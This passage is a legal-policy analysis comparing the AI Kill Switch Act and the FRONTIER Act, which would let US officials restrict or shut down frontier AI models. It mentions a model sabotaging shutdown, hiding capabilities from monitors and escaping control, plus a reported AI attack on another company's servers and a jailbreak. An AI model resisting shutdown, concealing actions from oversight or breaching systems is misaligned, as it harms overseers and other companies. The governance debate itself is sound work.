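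Both bills respond to a complaint that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein made four days after the June order. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when and by what standard to use it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the simpler bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit a model or shut it down, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a *covered incident* had occurred, which means one of these:

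- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

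The order must be proportionate, so it could be as mild as suspending one account. But it has no expiry date, and the Secretary doesn't have to warn the company or give it written reasons. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. A company that defies an order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

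The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it. The company must notify users as far as practicable, so they would at least learn that an order existed.

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill applies only after an incident has happened. The Amazon jailbreak would probably not have qualified. People got past Fable 5's filters, but the model did not resist a shutdown or hide anything, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. Amazon's researchers were also testing the model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

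That exclusion might apply even to the incident that prompted the bill, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's servers, but the sponsors could easily settle the question by redrafting the exclusion.

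New products pose a similar problem. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means the particular model, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June because it had been on sale for only three days. The Secretary could correct this by rule.

The bill also leaves export law as it is. Lutnick could have sent Anthropic the same letter the day after the bill passed.

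### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan lead the second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also deals with safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

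The procedure has four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but may also choose the hearing officer.
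3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. In June Anthropic heard different accounts of what would satisfy officials, so this provision alone would have been a large improvement. The Secretary must also send each order to Congress within three days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

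Courts would have a smaller role than under the Kill Switch Act. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The June order lasted 18 days, so Lutnick could have imposed and lifted it as a provisional order, leaving no final order to challenge. The bill preserves claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could argue, before a final order, that a particular provisional order punished it for its speech, the claim that Anthropic won in San Francisco. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims.

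The public would also have to wait for an explanation, because the Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. On the June timetable, the first published explanation would have come with the partial exemption of 26 June, two weeks after the models went offline.

The bill gives the Secretary a reason not to publish test methods. Before making a full finding, the Secretary must apply any methods the department has published that bear on the danger and attach the results, but has no such duty if the department has published none. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring publication.

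Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction that ignored this rule. But the rule applies only to restrictions imposed because of that risk. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could cite the same danger and keep using export controls. Without the government's internal records, a developer would struggle to prove that the real concern was catastrophic risk.

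### From the June draft to the end of the session

The FRONTIER Act came out of the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, opposed the draft within hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls the Act "still a visibility bill at heart" but adds that "this time" it comes with "a big stick attached", which suggests the draft had no comparable power to restrict a model.

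Neither bill had become law by the end of November. The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would let states keep more protective laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed.

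Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will set the House's agenda from January.

### Proposals from outside Congress

The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever law the government uses to restrict a model, including an open-weight one. That would prevent a Secretary from avoiding the safeguards by switching to export controls. The Center also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. This would be difficult because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Trump did so in 2019 when both chambers voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. An expiry date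 is more reliable because the restriction ends if Congress does nothing.

Rasser (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create a new agency to review the security of frontier models, with protections against industry influence. Congress would also create a narrow emergency power with proportionate remedies, because the article treats testing a model and restricting it as separate problems. Rasser argues that officials would keep using unsuitable emergency powers if the agency could only test models, and that nobody would know whether a restriction fitted the danger without a credible tester.

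The Kill Switch Act lists possible measures that might be proportionate remedies, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability, and moving essential work to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would allow restrictions on particular users or purposes. In June, officials could have started by limiting Fable 5's cybersecurity functions and let customers keep using it for other work, if Anthropic could reliably separate the two.

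*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require the government to publish binding safety standards first. Officials could still use an emergency power against an imminent threat that those standards did not yet address, subject to prompt court review. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the whole process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Officials would then have evidence about a model before an emergency arose.

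*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning system for AI that companies use internally, and takes seriously the risk that the regulator running it would retaliate against companies or demand backdoors. One of its remedies is a sunset clause, under which the regulator's powers end unless the legislature periodically renews them. This differs from an expiry date on a single order, and a government could adopt both.

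Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to keep a register of important decisions, recording who decided, who objected beforehand and what happened next. They would extend it to government programmes that use frontier AI, where officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence. The same rule would suit emergency orders. Under it, the public would have learned about the June order from a signed official entry stating its legal basis, even if the evidence had stayed secret.

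| Test | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Center for American Progress | Rasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard | A list of incidents in the statute | A definition in the statute, but no duty to publish test methods | Clear requirements, still to be written | Standardised evaluation by a new agency |
| Reasons | To Congress, with no deadline | To the developer and Congress, and to the public for a final order | Mandatory disclosure | Written determinations |
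| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | "Temporary", with no figure | Strict limits |
| Independent review | The D.C. Circuit, immediately | A federal court, but only after a final order | Courts, and possibly Congress | Courts |
| Remedy for error | A court can set the order aside | The Secretary must lift an unjustified order, and a court can set aside a final one | A court or Congress could end the restriction | The restriction ends without independent support |

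Neither bill would compensate a developer or its customers for a mistaken order. A good compromise would combine the FRONTIER Act's rules on the reasons for an order and its expiry with the Kill Switch Act's immediate access to a court.

### How narrow should the trigger be?

A narrow trigger protects developers from officials who interpret "emergency" too broadly, but it may miss a danger that nobody foresaw. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, so it might not cover a model that helped thousands of criminals commit small, separate frauds. The Kill Switch Act would not let officials act on convincing evidence of an imminent disaster unless one of its listed incidents had already occurred.

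A general clause for other grave dangers would cover these cases, but officials would be tempted to use it for everything. Congress could discourage that by making orders under the clause expire sooner, for example after seven days instead of 30. Officials could then still respond to an unforeseen danger, but they would have to persuade a judge sooner than under a published ground.

Mehta borrows another possibility from banking, where regulators publish an indicator of risky lending and must explain their decisions with reference to it, but are not bound by it. An AI regulator could publish a score for dangerous capabilities and use it the same way. A high score would not automatically stop a model, and officials who acted against a model with a low score would have to explain why.

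### What can stay secret?

A fully public threshold could help attackers, so an emergency law could put test questions and intelligence reports in a secret annex. It should still require officials to publish the AI ability that worries them, the level of harm and the procedure.

The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this. The Secretary could remove sensitive material from a published order but would have to describe and justify the omission. Congress would receive a version that is unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The annex is much easier to defend if a judge and a security-cleared lawyer for the developer can also read it. Otherwise, officials could move their weakest evidence into the annex, where nobody could challenge it.

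### When should an order end?

When an emergency order expires automatically, a dangerous model could go back on sale on a date that both the developer and any waiting attacker would know in advance. An emergency law therefore needs a way to renew orders, but repeated renewals can make a temporary power permanent. US presidents, for example, have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

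The FRONTIER Act does not limit the number of renewals, and the same Secretary makes each new finding. It would be better to make each renewal harder than the last. The first extension could require a judge's approval, and any extension beyond six months could require an act of Congress. A model might still be dangerous after six months, but by then the government would have had time to write a rule.

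### Specialist or ordinary judges?

Judges on a specialist court could hold security clearances, learn the technology and hear a case within days. The United States already has such a court for secret surveillance, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It usually hears only from the government, which makes it a poor model for disputes in which the developer may know more about the evidence than officials do. An AI court would also have few orders to review, so its judges would gain experience slowly and might come to rely on the agency that appeared in every case.

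Ordinary federal judges are more independent and can appoint technical experts. Their main disadvantage is that they are slower. The FRONTIER Act would send every case to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. This seems the better choice, as long as the court can hear the case while a provisional order is still in force.

### Would the power be abused, or come too late?

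*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bills answer some of this. Each names one secretary, and the FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But Congress should choose one department, because if it passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security and Commerce could act against the same model on different grounds, with different appeals processes.

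The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that a shutdown order works fully only on closed models that a company hosts. That limits the power's reach, although the models that worried officials in June were hosted. The paper also recommends exemptions for legitimate research and small developers.

Others fear that a kill switch would itself cause a disaster, as Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its title. A mechanism for shutting down important software would certainly attract hackers, but under the Kill Switch Act each company would keep its own mechanism and carry out the order itself, so an attacker could not disable every model by breaking into one government system. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when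 writing the rules.

Political abuse is a more serious objection. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, warns that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit crises "or to invent them". The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to the latest models before an election and refusing it to the other party's. It also imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family may have invested.

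Rasser replies that critics who expect a new agency to become politicised have the problem backwards, because decisions already depend on private pressure and unchecked corporate claims. This argument is convincing if the new law replaces the old powers, but much less so if it adds another one, as the Kill Switch Act would. This is why the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause matters. Congress should extend it to any restriction based on a model's capabilities, whatever danger officials cite.

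Other critics think a shutdown power comes too late if nobody checks models before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that "we can't wait until Americans are harmed to act." It proposes independent examiners inside AI companies and public hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

The Kill Switch Act can fairly be criticised for letting the government act only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary stop a model during development or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess their safeguards. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.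 But earlier checks would not remove the need for an emergency power, because tests can miss problems, as they did with Fable 5.

### A model order applied to June

The following procedure is an illustration, not a proposal before Congress:

1. An official can restrict a model for 72 hours, and must give the developer written reasons with the order.
2. To continue the restriction, the official must apply to a federal judge before the 72 hours run out. The judge holds a closed hearing within a week of the original order.
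3. If the judge agrees, the restriction can last up to 30 days from the start. It then expires unless the agency has published a proposed standard for comment. If it has, the judge can extend the order once, for 60 days.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, so he would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June to apply to a judge. Both models could still have gone offline on Friday night. But if he was relying on the Amazon findings, he would have had to put them in writing and explain how they related to the risk of foreign military use.

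The hearing would have been due by Friday 19 June, a federal holiday, so the judge would probably have held it on Thursday. Anthropic could have asked other experts to reproduce the jailbreak and shown whether rival models found the same flaws. Officials could have presented CAISI's test results and any secret evidence about who had access to Mythos 5. The judge could have upheld only part of the order. For example, if the evidence concerned access to Mythos 5, the judge could have released Fable 5 and limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Lutnick granted an exemption of that kind eight days later.

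A judge might also have sided with the government on everything. The restriction would then have expired on 12 July unless officials proposed a standard first. Thirty days is short, but they would have needed only a draft, which they could have published quickly using the export-control system's temporary 0Y521 category.

The government could try to get around these limits by issuing a new 72-hour order every three days, so the law should forbid repeat orders unless the facts have materially changed, as the FRONTIER Act does. It could also propose a meaningless standard to gain another 60 days, so the judge should check that the standard addresses the danger cited in the original order.

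Compensation is more difficult, because officials might hesitate when they should act if the government had to pay for every mistaken shutdown. A narrower rule would make the government pay only when officials missed the deadline for going to court or a judge found that they had no reasonable basis for the order. Customers would still go uncompensated for an honest mistake, but in most cases the first hearing would limit the disruption to about a week.

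The 30-day limit also has a flaw. Lutnick withdrew the June order after 18 days, so the deadline for proposing a standard would never have arrived. The government could have negotiated privately, lifted the restriction on day 29 and published nothing. If an order lasts beyond the first hearing, the duty to propose a standard should therefore continue even after the order is withdrawn. Officials would then have had to publish a draft standard by 12 July, even though Fable 5 was already available again.
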